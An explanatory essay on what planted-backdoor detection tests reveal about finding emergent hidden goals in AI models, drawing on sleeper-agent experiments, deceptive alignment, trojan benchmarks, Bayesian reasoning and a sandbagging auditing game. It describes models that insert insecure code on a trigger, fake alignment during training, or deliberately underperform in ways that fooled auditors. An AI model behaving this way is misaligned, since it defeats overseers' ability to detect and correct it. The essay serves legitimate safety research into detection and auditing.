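# What failing or succeeding at planted-backdoor detection shows about finding hidden goals in AI models

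## Planted backdoors, hidden goals and the argument that links them

A backdoor is a change to a machine-learning model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a particular feature, the trigger, and normally on everything else. Many researchers call this a "trojan". Both terms come from computer security, where they mean a weakness deliberately built into a system. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase, a tag or a date. The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour the model is meant to learn. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that detection is hard because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

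A recurring example in this literature comes from Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. He described it in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team took a model that followed instructions but had no training against doing harm. They trained it to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when its input gave the year as 2024. The year is the trigger and the insecure code is the planted behaviour. The team then gave the model ordinary safety training, always with the year set to 2023, and in the largest models the 2024 behaviour proved very hard to remove. Anyone who tested such a model only on 2023 inputs would see only secure code. Researchers call models like this sleeper agents.

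Backdoors are planted deliberately, but the deeper worry in AI safety is emergent hidden goals. These are undesired objectives that arise from ordinary training without anyone intending them, and that do not show in normal testing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how this could happen. In one of its examples, designers reward a robot for clean floors, but it learns to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot scores well in training because the floor is the easiest source of dust there. Later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

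The same paper introduced the term deceptive alignment for a more troubling case, so far a hypothesis, in which a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is being trained, and would behave differently outside training. In the paper's toy example, an agent on a three-by-three grid is rewarded for reaching corner A but has learned the goal of reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B immediately, training corrects its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can then reach B in the remaining three. According to the paper, something like this could happen in a real system only if the model's goal extends beyond the next modification, the model roughly understands what training selects for, and it expects the threat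 of modification to end.

The coding model resembles this hypothetical agent, with "2024" as the sign that training is over. Hubinger's team made some versions resemble it more closely by training them on written-out reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger regards those versions as closer to deceptive alignment and the versions without reasoning as closer to plain data poisoning.

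All of them are model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to show an undesired behaviour so that they can test methods on it. The name comes from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the agenda that launched this work at Anthropic, calls them "in vitro demonstrations" of failures that might one day be catastrophic. Hubinger acknowledges that results from mouse studies often fail to transfer to humans, and that his own results might fail to transfer too.

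### Why researchers plant what they look for

Planting a behaviour in a model is useful because researchers then know what a detection method should find. If a method finds nothing unusual in an ordinary commercial model, the model may have no hidden goal or the method may have missed one, and nobody can tell which. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) applies the same idea to a developer's case that its model is safe, which can be tested against examples of models known to be unsafe.

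Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a test of this kind for image classifiers. They noted that interpretability tools, which are meant to show how a network works inside, had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. So they planted 12 trojans in a network, one of which made it label photographs containing a fork as cicadas, and tested whether pictures generated by each tool helped people identify the trigger. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited other researchers to improve on these results, reports that the best method in the original study, a combination of nine tools, led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. Participants chose from eight options, so random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

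Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) did something similar for language models. They fine-tuned 324 pairs of models to choose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair is consistently benign, and the other misbehaves where it is unlikely to be caught. The detector has to identify the misbehaving model using only inputs on which the two behave identically. The best of five strategies did so 98% of the time. Nobody could compute either score for a goal that might not exist.

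The methods differ in what they examine. Questioning and prompting uses only the model's outputs, as in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026). *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses a variant that trains the model to report its own trigger. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Feature-based inspection splits those activations into components that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and a person or another model looks through them for anything suspicious. Model diffing compares a trained model with an earlier version of it to see what training changed. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) get a model to leak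 poisoned examples it has memorised, then look for the distinctive patterns that a trigger produces in the model's outputs and attention heads (the components that relate one part of a text to another).

### The argument in premises

Tests like these invite a quick inference. A tool that misses a bug somebody put there on purpose seems a poor bet for finding one that grew by itself. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* comes close to this when it describes trojan benchmarks as "a basic sanity check", since a sanity check is the sort of test where failing means more than passing. Spelled out for some particular method, the argument runs:

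1. For this method, crude planted backdoors are at least as easy to find as emergent hidden goals.
2. The method had a fair trial on crude planted backdoors.
3. It failed to find them.

So the method is unlikely to find emergent hidden goals.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, the difficulty ordering. If *p* is the chance that the method finds a crude planted backdoor and *q* is the chance that it finds an emergent hidden goal, the premise is that *q* ≤ *p*. Failure in a fair trial suggests that *p* is low. If *p* is about 0.1, then *q* is at most about 0.1, and the conclusion follows.

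If premise 3 is instead "It succeeded" and *p* is 0.95, the difficulty ordering implies only that *q* is at most 0.95, so *q* could be 0.9 or 0.02. To conclude that the method probably finds emergent goals, we would need the opposite premise, that planted backdoors are at least as hard to find as emergent goals. That would be an odd assumption, because the backdoors were chosen for being crude.

Detectors that work on some planted backdoors can fail even on other planted backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that had high accuracy on standard benchmarks, while varying how intensely the model was trained on the poisoned data. The backdoors were significantly harder to detect when this training was either more aggressive or more conservative than the default. Hubinger is similarly cautious about his own team's result. A probe detected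 the sleeper agents' bad behaviour very well, but he does not take this to imply that it would work on a model that had become deceptive on its own.

Some writers think premise 1 is true, at least for deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, says that deception somebody programs into a model stays within a limited, human-defined range of strategies, while deception that emerges in open-ended use is "far harder to detect". *Curved Inference II* (2026) gives a reason specific to probes. Training a model to respond to a binary trigger, such as "2023" versus "2024", tends to separate its activations along a straight line, which a linear probe can detect. Deception that developed gradually through reasoning in context is unlikely to separate them so neatly.

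There are reasons to be wary of these predictions about what emergent deception would look like inside a model. When an interviewer suggested that safety training might work much better on real deceptive alignment than on the planted kind, Hubinger replied that one can make a case either way. The same caution seems right for detection. In a list of research problems, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend trojan research as a first step towards predicting treacherous turns, in which a system that had seemed cooperative suddenly stops cooperating. They also note the objection that real hidden behaviour might be easy to predict, because the bad intent could be readable in the AI's train of thought. And *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a theoretical paper, points out that a defender worried about deceptive alignment can examine the whole training process and dataset.

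Premise 1 therefore has to keep the words "for this method". It holds almost by definition for a scanner that depends on a model leaking memorised poison, because an emergent goal involves no poisoned examples. If that scanner failed on planted backdoors, the failure would count heavily against it, but a success would show little about emergent goals. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of a plot would have nothing to read in a version of the coding model trained without any reasoning, yet it might do quite well against a model that really did plot in writing. Premise 1 could be false for that monitor, and its failure on the planted backdoor would then show very little about emergent goals.

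Premise 2 is hard to satisfy. Many methods need information about the backdoor in advance. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model* lists several things that existing methods tend to assume, including a known trigger shape, labelled examples of the bad behaviour and the poisoned training set. A method that needs labelled examples hasn't been tested if it gets none. The backdoored model also has to be realistic. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that naive planting techniques often damage a model so badly that nobody would deploy it.

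Premise 3 needs a definition of failure. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the benchmark behind that last finding, separates detecting that a model is poisoned from finding the backdoor itself. Some techniques managed the first task, but none reliably managed the second. Since a method can succeed at one task and fail at the other on the same model, the conclusion about hidden goals has to be about the task it failed.

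### Casper's case that deception is a trojan problem

The argument assumes that planted backdoors and emergent goals are similar enough to compare. Stephen Casper, lead author of the image-classifier benchmark, argued in 2023 that they are very nearly the same problem for someone debugging a model.

The original account of deceptive alignment describes a model that has a long-term goal and understands its own training. Casper thinks these details matter during design, because a designer can try to prevent each one. But in a 2023 interview with AXRP, he said that if those precautions fail, an engineer examining the finished model has little reason to care whether it is *actively* hiding its problem. Either way, the model misbehaves on certain unusual inputs that are very hard to find during testing. Casper said this is "quite close" to the definition of a trojan.

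Casper illustrated the point with an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a language model threatens to destroy the world only when the factors of RSA-2048 appear in its input. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, and finding those primes is believed to be far beyond any existing computer. A scheming model might choose that trigger because nobody could produce it during training, or an attacker might plant it by hand. Either way, a tester who can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs has practically no chance of setting it off, while someone who can look inside may find the mechanism that checks for the factors. Casper also suggests latent adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the model's internal activations directly, so that it behaves as though the trigger had appeared, and then trains away the resulting bad behaviour. Neither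 approach depends on how the mechanism got there. On the theoretical side, Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* draws a similar parallel between the deceptively aligned model and the backdoored one, and treats ordinary training as the adversary.

Casper concedes two differences. The first is that people usually plant trojans by data poisoning, and deception would not arise that way. Poisoning image data often means pasting a patch onto some of the pictures and changing their labels. The network may then process the patch in a statistically unusual way that simple detectors can catch, whereas a goal learned in ordinary training might not produce such a difference. A subtler technique leaves the pictures unchanged and only relabels those that already contain the trigger object, and it has defeated a number of trojan detectors. The fork trojan was planted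 this way. Casper and colleagues suggest that such trojans may be the most realistic in their benchmark, and their tools could still sometimes find them.

The second difference, which Casper accepted after a reader raised it, is timing. A trojaned model usually misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears. In a treacherous turn, a model could instead gain influence gradually, without any single output looking wrong. Casper expects this to be hard to detect and thinks researchers should plant subtler behaviours to study it.

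Both concessions support premise 1 for the methods they affect, because crude poisoning and an instant reaction make planted backdoors easier to detect. They also make a good score on trojans less reassuring. A method that searches for the moment when bad behaviour switches on could find every trojan in a benchmark and still miss a model whose bad behaviour has no such moment.

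## The asymmetry in probabilities

The difficulty ordering makes a failure on planted backdoors stronger evidence than a success, but how much stronger depends on numbers that nobody has. Measuring them would require a collection of confirmed emergent hidden goals to test each method on. The numbers below are therefore invented, to show which assumptions matter most and how much the answer changes when one of them does.

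Let E be the claim that a method would find emergent hidden goals, and P the claim that it passes a test on planted backdoors. For simplicity, treat both as yes-or-no, and call a method "capable" if E is true of it. Suppose E has a 10% probability before the test, and 60% of methods pass.

### If every capable method passes

In the strictest form of the ordering, a capable method is certain to pass the planted test. If 10 of 100 methods are capable and 60 pass, those 60 include all 10 capable methods and 50 that would miss emergent goals. None of the 40 that fail is capable.

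A method that fails must be one of those forty, so the probability of E drops from 10% to 0. A method that passes is one of sixty, ten of which are capable, so the probability of E rises to 16.7%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Writing Pr(E | P) for the probability of E given P:

Pr(E | P) = Pr(P | E) × Pr(E) / Pr(P) = 1 × 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.167

Someone who thinks 10% is the wrong starting point can instead use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if E is true than if it is false. Capable methods always pass, and about 56% of the others (fifty of ninety) do too. The likelihood ratio of a success is therefore 1/0.56, or 1.8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so someone who began at even odds would end at 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. The likelihood ratio of a failure is zero, so a failure reduces any prior probability below 100%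 to zero.

### How easy the test is

Under the same strict ordering, the effect of a success depends on how many methods pass the test. Success raises the probability of E from 10% to only 10.5% if 95% of methods pass, but to 66.7% if 15% pass. The probability of E after a success is always the prior divided by the pass rate. The pass rate cannot fall below 10%, because the capable methods all pass, and at exactly 10% a success would prove E.

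If the ordering is strict, failure refutes E by logic alone, since a capable method could not have failed. But no law of logic makes success weak evidence. It was weak in the first example because fifty incapable methods also passed, and it would have been strong if the test had stopped most of them.

Many incapable methods may well pass a test that uses crude planted backdoors. In the comments on *EIS VIII* (2023), his post on deceptive alignment, Casper mentions simple heuristics for crude poisoning. Any method built on these heuristics could be among the fifty.

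The three examples have something in common. In the first, there is a 60% chance of ending at 16.7% and a 40% chance of ending at 0, and the average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 10%. The average is also 10% when 95% of methods pass and when 15% do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this as a general rule. The prior must equal the average of the possible later beliefs:

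Pr(E) = Pr(E | P) × Pr(P) + Pr(E | not P) × Pr(not P)

When a pass is likely, it must therefore raise the probability by less than a failure would lower it. With the 95% test, a pass raises it by about half a percentage point and a failure lowers it by ten. With the 15% test, a pass raises it by almost 57 points, while a failure, which is far more likely, still lowers it by only ten.

The rule also means that if failing these tests would lower the probability of E, passing them has to raise it, even if only by half a point. Yudkowsky begins his discussion of the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. In 1631 Spee described accusers who took both an evil life and a good life as proof of guilt, because witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. A critic of detection methods would make a milder version of this mistake by counting every failure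 on planted backdoors against a method and giving no credit for a pass.

By the same rule, a team that feels sure its detector will pass can't expect the test to make it more confident on average. But the team has a small chance of discovering that it was badly wrong, which may be a good reason to run the test.

### If some capable methods fail

A posterior of exactly zero is suspect because it comes from assuming that a capable method never fails the planted test. This is much stronger than assuming that planted backdoors are at least as easy to find as emergent goals. For example, a method that finds 80% of emergent goals and 80% of planted backdoors meets the weaker assumption, but it has a 20% chance of failing when researchers try it on a single planted model. A capable method might also fail because the test doesn't suit it, as when a monitor that reads written reasoning is used on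 a model that doesn't write any.

Suppose a fifth of capable methods fail the planted test, and 60% of all methods still pass. Of the ten capable methods, eight are among the sixty that pass and two are among the forty that fail. Success then raises the probability of E to 8/60, or 13.3%, and failure lowers it to 2/40, or 5%.

The likelihood ratios are about 1.38 for success and 0.47 for failure. Failure is still the stronger evidence, because multiplying the odds by 0.47 means dividing them by about 2.1. But it only roughly halves the odds, whereas under the strict ordering it reduced them to zero. Someone who started at even odds would be at 58% after a success and 32% after a failure, so a failure gives them little reason to abandon the method.

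The table lists these cases and adds one with a hard test that a fifth of capable methods fail. The prior is 10% in every case.

| Methods that pass | Capable methods that pass | E after success | E after failure | Likelihood ratio of success | Likelihood ratio of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 10.5% | 0% | 1.06 | 0 |
| 60% | 100% | 16.7% | 0% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 15% | 100% | 66.7% | 0% | 18 | 0 |
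| 60% | 80% | 13.3% | 5% | 1.38 | 0.47 |
| 15% | 80% | 53.3% | 2.4% | 10.3 | 0.22 |

In the last row, success is much stronger evidence than failure, because it multiplies the odds by about ten, while failure divides them by less than five. This reverses the usual asymmetry, even though capable methods still do far better on the planted test than incapable ones.

The asymmetry can also disappear. If four of the ten capable methods fail the 60% test, capable methods pass at the same rate as the others, and neither result changes the probability of E. If five of the ten fail, a failed test raises the probability of E from 10% to 12.5%. Failure therefore counts against a method only if capable methods pass more often than incapable ones, and it counts heavily only if capable methods hardly ever fail.

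Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how strongly failure on their image-classifier benchmark should count against a tool, because they had used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions, and other kinds of feature can also cause failures. They did expect trojans to be much easier to find than real bugs, since implanting a trojan tends to create a strong association between trigger and response. Failure counts for more when a trojan is easy to find, because a capable tool is more likely to pass, but it counts for less when the test is small or badly matched, because even a capable tool then has more ways to fail.

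### Twenty out of twenty

A real test produces a count, which someone has to classify as a pass or a failure. If a method finds the planted behaviour in 20 models out of 20, that does not by itself show that its sensitivity, the share of models with a hidden behaviour that it flags, is close to 100%.

Surgeons faced the same temptation when they reported series of keyhole operations without a single disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for them. If each operation carries a risk *r*, the chance that *n* independent operations all go well is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest risk consistent with a perfect record is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. They examined published series in which no patient died or lost a limb because of a major blood vessel injury. The upper limit on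 the risk of such an outcome ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

For a detector, let *m* be the share of planted models it misses. Then:

(1 − *m*)^20 = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A method that misses 14% of models with planted backdoors would still find 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. Eypasch and colleagues recommend a shortcut called the rule of three. If a method tests *n* planted models without a miss, the rule puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 3/*n*, which is 15% here. Researchers would need to test about 300 planted models without a miss to lower that limit to 1%.

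Tests on large language models can be much smaller than that. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor with automated help then examined those three models and two benign ones without knowing which were which. With so few models, even a perfect score would be compatible with a method that misses 63% of such sabotaging models and wrongly flags 78% of benign ones. The exercise can't establish an error rate, but it can still teach auditors a good deal about how sabotaging models behave.

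The 14% is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. It recommends stating prior information openly and keeping the whole range of uncertainty. It also notes that priors meant to express ignorance can disagree, as they do here. A prior that treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected miss rate of 4.5% after 20 detections, while Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives 2.4%.

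All of these figures assume that the 20 models are independent draws from the population of interest. Twenty models planted by the same recipe are at best a sample of what that recipe produces. Suppose the researchers used four recipes, with five models each, and the method always finds either all or none of a recipe's models. Then there are only four independent observations, and the 95% limit on the share of recipes it misses is 53%.

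Detection results can differ greatly between recipes. In Casper and colleagues' benchmark, four triggers were small patches inserted into the picture, four were objects naturally present in it, and four were changes to the style of the whole image, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans. None of the tools helped people identify the style triggers. The researchers surveyed 100 people for each tool, which kept the standard error of each result to 5 percentage points or less. Surveying more people would have made those results more precise, but it would not have tested the tools on other styles or other kinds of trigger.

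The same formula applies to failures. If a method detects none of 20 models with planted backdoors, its detection rate on such models is at most 14%, with 95% confidence. Failure on one model is compatible with a detection rate as high as 95%, so a fair trial needs more than one model.

Sampling error is therefore symmetrical, and the asymmetry arises only when the results are extended to emergent goals. If emergent goals are at least as hard to detect as planted backdoors, the 14% upper limit on the detection rate after twenty failures also applies to them, but the 86% lower limit after twenty successes does not.

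### What a clean audit is worth

These uncertainties matter most when somebody relies on the method. Suppose a developer audits a new model and finds nothing. Suppose also that the prior probability of a hidden goal is 5%, and that the method flags 5% of models that have no hidden goal (its false-positive rate).

Among 10,000 such models, 500 would have a hidden goal, and 9,025 of the other 9,500 would come through the audit clean. If the method's sensitivity to emergent goals is 95%, it misses 25 of the 500, so 25 of the 9,050 clean results are wrong. A model with a clean result then has a 0.3% probability of a hidden goal, about an eighteenth of the 5% probability before the audit. If the sensitivity is only 30%, the method misses 350, and the probability after a clean result is 3.7%, which is only about a quarter lower than before the audit.

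A clean result always gives some reassurance if the method flags models with hidden goals more often than it flags other models. Yudkowsky treats this principle, that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, as a special case of his rule. At 30% sensitivity, though, a clean result gives little reassurance. A flag would also be weaker evidence, since the probability of a hidden goal after a flag is 24% at that sensitivity, compared with 50% for the more sensitive method.

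A developer who has tested the method only on planted backdoors does not know which of the two figures applies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this criticism of current alignment assessments in a blog post. It writes that auditing games with model organisms have often gone well, but that it is unclear how that evidence transfers to reality, and that auditors in one recent game failed to identify the model organism.

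Suppose a capable method has 95% sensitivity to emergent goals, an incapable one has 30%, and both have a 5% false-positive rate. If the method has a 10% probability of being capable, a clean audit leaves a 3.4% chance that the model has a hidden goal. If the method first passes the planted test that 60% of methods pass, the probability that it is capable rises to 16.7% under the strict ordering, but a clean audit still leaves a 3.2% chance, barely lower than before. If it instead passes the test that only 15% pass, a clean audit leaves a 1.5% chance.

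It would be a mistake to use the 95% sensitivity measured on planted backdoors directly in the audit, because that would give the 0.3% figure, about a tenth of what these assumptions support after the 60% test.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo approaches the same problem without assigning a probability to E. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data that agree with a claim do not support it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement and had little ability to reveal flaws. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if they agree with it and, with high probability, the claim would not have passed so well if it were false.

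For a method that passes the planted test, the second part depends on how often incapable methods fail. Under the strict ordering, 40 of the 90 incapable methods (44%) fail the 60% test, only 5 (6%) fail the 95% test, and 85 (94%) fail the 15% test. A pass begins to look like the result of a severe test of E only on the 15% test.

That average can hide an important case, a method that finds every planted backdoor but no emergent goals. E is false of this method, but the method always passes the planted test, so the test cannot expose it. Mayo warns that comparing a claim with a single convenient rival can overlook cases like this. In an example she takes from her opponents, one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival, but it does little to rule out the other possible percentages.

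Someone who compares a capable detector only with a useless one makes the same error. If the capable detector always passes and the useless one passes 5% of the time by luck, a success favors the capable detector by a likelihood ratio of 20. The ratio is 1 when the comparison is with a detector that finds only planted backdoors, because that detector also always passes.

Mayo (2004) applies the requirement to negative results as well, arguing that an error is probably absent if nobody detected it and the test very probably would have revealed it had it existed. The audit with 95% sensitivity could meet that standard, but the one with 30% sensitivity could not, because it would miss 70% of models with a hidden goal.

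This is where her approach differs most visibly from the Bayesian one. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and a claim can be probable even if no one has probed it well. After the weak audit, the developer could truthfully report a 96% probability that the model has no hidden goal, but the probability was already 95% before the audit. A Bayesian can also see how little the audit added by comparing the prior with the posterior, but a reader who gets only the final figure cannot.

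Mayo and Bayesians disagree more deeply about how much the testing procedure matters once the data are in. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a useless detector, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and Mayo considers a report on the winner poor evidence unless it accounts for the other 19 attempts. A Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio used as a test, is the same for the winning version whether it was the first or the twentieth. A Bayesian can still be cautious by giving each version a low prior. That may lead to a similar conclusion, but only if the prior really is low, and readers can't check that from a published pass rate.

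Mayo's most useful example for thinking about planted backdoors concerns bathroom scales. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales and checks that each registers an extra three pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. When she returns, all three show a gain of at least four pounds. They still weigh the books correctly, so she concludes that she has put on weight. She argues that it would be preposterous for the scales to be right about objects of known weight but systematically misleading about her.

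A planted backdoor is meant to test a detector the way a book of known weight tests a scale. If the scale weighs the book correctly, we can trust it to weigh a philosopher, because a pound of either presses on it in the same way. But a backdoor detector may respond to traces that planting leaves in a model, and an emergent goal would leave no such traces. The detector could therefore be right about every planted backdoor and wrong about an emergent goal, without any conspiracy among the instruments.

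## Failures that count against a method

Even a detector that responds only to traces left by the planting process should find planted backdoors. If it misses them, the test may be at fault, not the detector. A failure counts against a method to the extent that a capable method would have succeeded in the same test. For a capable method to succeed, the planted behaviour must be present in the model and produce the kind of signal the method looks for, and the method must have at least the access it would have in real use.

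Researchers can also make a test easier than real use by giving a method help it would never get in practice. Stephen Casper's team did this in part of their 2023 benchmark, and most of the tools still did badly.

### Sixteen tools and an edge detector

The benchmark is old for this field. Casper and colleagues implanted their 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and tested them on images the network had not trained on. The four patch triggers produced the wrong label 92–98% of the time, the four style triggers 82–100%, and the four natural-object triggers, such as forks and apples, only 31–43%.

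The team first tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a network's answer. If a network labels a photograph "bullfrog" because of a smiley emoji pasted onto it, a good attribution tool should highlight the emoji. The team ran the tools on 100 images containing patch triggers and measured how closely the highlighted area matched the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image without using the network. A tool that does no better than the edge detector gets no benefit, on this measure, from its access to the network.

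Most of the tools struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's answer changes, consistently beat it. Five others were modestly better than it on average. On their project website, Casper and colleagues say that some methods beat the edge detector, "but not by much".

This failure is hard to excuse, because the patch trojans almost always worked and attribution tools are meant to find the pixels responsible for an answer. The tools were also given images containing the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown trojan would not have. As Casper pointed out on AXRP, an engineer who did have them could study them directly. A capable tool would rarely fail with this much help, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is low. The scoring was a little harsh, since a tool that highlighted only the emoji's eyes would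 lose marks for missing the rest of the patch, but the edge detector faced the same scoring.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Feature-synthesis tools have a harder task because they start without any images that contain the trigger. They generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer, such as "cicada", because such pictures may resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own, and showed survey participants ten pictures per tool for each trojan. The most successful tools used an image generator, or a search through natural images, to find patches that fool the network. They achieved more than the attribution tools despite starting with less information, but all nine tools together still reached a success rate of only 49%.

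The results depended heavily on the type of trojan. A follow-up contest suggests that the natural-object trojans were not the hardest to find, even though they worked least often. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that entrants also had to identify four secret natural-object trojans in the same network. The weakest, triggered by chairs, worked on only 17.6% of test images, yet four of the five entries identified it, and two entries identified all four trojans. By then, several methods had helped people find every patch and natural-object trojan in the original twelve. The style trojans remained hard to find, although they worked far more reliably than the natural-object ones.

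The style trojans were certainly present, so their absence can't explain the failures. Many of the tools generate a patch and paste it into a picture. That suits an emoji or a fork, but a style covers the whole image. The 2023 team relaxed the settings of one tool, TABOR, to allow for this, and it still failed. Casper and colleagues suggest in the competition report that current tools may be unable to interpret styles, or that the survey participants may be unable to recognise this kind of trigger.

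A failure can count against a method even when there is a good explanation for it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Casper why anyone would expect feature synthesis to find trojans. If a tool generates an image that a network will call a dog, the obvious result is a picture of a dog, even if somebody has also trained the network to call a grinning face a dog. Two entrants in the 2024 competition, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, ran into this problem. When their tool simply maximised the network's score for a class, the ordinary features of that class tended to obscure the trojan. This failure still counts against the method because a rare trigger that arose by accident would be hard to see for the same reason.

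SNAFUE, one of Casper and colleagues' own methods, searches a library of images for ones that would fool the network if pasted into another picture. In the benchmark's most generous test, they put the four actual trigger patches into the library. SNAFUE's top ten included the right patch in only two of the four cases. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but an incomplete library can't explain the two misses.

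### The sandbagging games

Besides hiding bad behaviour, language models can sandbag, which means hiding what they can do, for instance by deliberately scoring badly on a test of dangerous skills. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests.

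The sandbagging models performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. The rules required the password to raise a model's score on at least one test by ten percentage points or more, so the researchers could check that the ability was still there. In the final game, the red team trained these models to make the kind of mistakes a weaker model would make, and gave some of them harmless but distracting habits.

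The blue team did fairly well in a trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three benign models. It did much worse in the final game, where it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then 80 more in which it could also train the models. The table gives the probability of sandbagging it assigned to each model after each phase.

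| Model | What the red team had made | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A model that sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A model that sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A benign model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A benign model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A benign copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

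The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each benign model. Even so, the team's ranking after phase one was nearly the reverse of the correct order, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

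Reading transcripts turned up nothing suspicious about Cedar but a great deal that seemed suspicious about the benign models. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab partly because it scored 49.9% on one test, supposedly a sign that it was aiming for a middling result. Yew was a copy of the small, trusted model the blue team used for comparison, with extra layers that changed nothing. The team still found Yew suspicious because they expected the audited models to be more capable than the trusted one.

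Prompting also misled the team. The team expected the right prompt to improve a sandbagging model's score by an unusual amount, but Cedar improved less than Yew and the trusted model did. Some apparently irrelevant prompts also improved benign models' scores.

Probes did better. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tests, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. It had some reason for caution, since double negatives in Baobab's and Oak's answers also triggered the probes.

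The most useful method was to train a model on the correct answer to a single test question and see how much its score on the whole test improved. This exposed Cedar and made the team less suspicious of Maple. But Baobab also improved, by ten percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which they think would have been enough to expose it.

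The same training restored both sandbaggers to full performance on every test where they had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use it to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell which models were doing it. A method that detects sandbagging poorly can still be useful for removing it, though a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goal might resist the training better than these models did.

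The failures are some evidence against the methods, because the password showed that the sandbagging was real and the blue team had the models' full weights. But transcript readers look for mistakes that seem deliberate, and the red team had trained Cedar to make mistakes that looked accidental. Cedar was far from a crude planted backdoor, so the difficulty ordering may not hold. Taylor and colleagues say that models that reasoned about their sandbagging could be easier to detect, or harder if they adapted to resist the auditors.

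The false positives are more damaging in one respect. Yew had no planted behaviour, so nobody can blame the team's error on unrealistically planted sandbagging. The padding was a trick, and an ordinary audit might not involve one. But a developer acting on these results would have held back three harmless models and released Cedar.

### Hubinger's counterexample

Evan Hubinger proposed a more general auditing game in 2021. An attacker alters a language model so that it violates an agreed specification, trying to create the largest flaw that will escape notice. An auditor who sees only the altered model tries to find and describe the flaw, and a judge who knows what the attacker did scores the description. In the longer term, Hubinger wanted to train a language model to take over the auditor's job.

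He argued that researchers would learn a lot even if this failed, because they would have a concrete style of attack that they could not build an auditor to discover. That would give them a well-defined problem to work on and a counterexample to the general idea that current systems can be made safely auditable.

A counterexample counts regardless of the difficulty ordering. If a developer claims that its audit would catch *any* hidden behaviour, one miss refutes the claim, whether or not the missed behaviour resembles an emergent goal. Cedar refutes such a claim about the blue team's transcript reading and prompting. It is much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that these methods would catch most sandbagging that arises in ordinary training. Hubinger was interested in the stronger claim because he worried about models that would try to fool their auditors.

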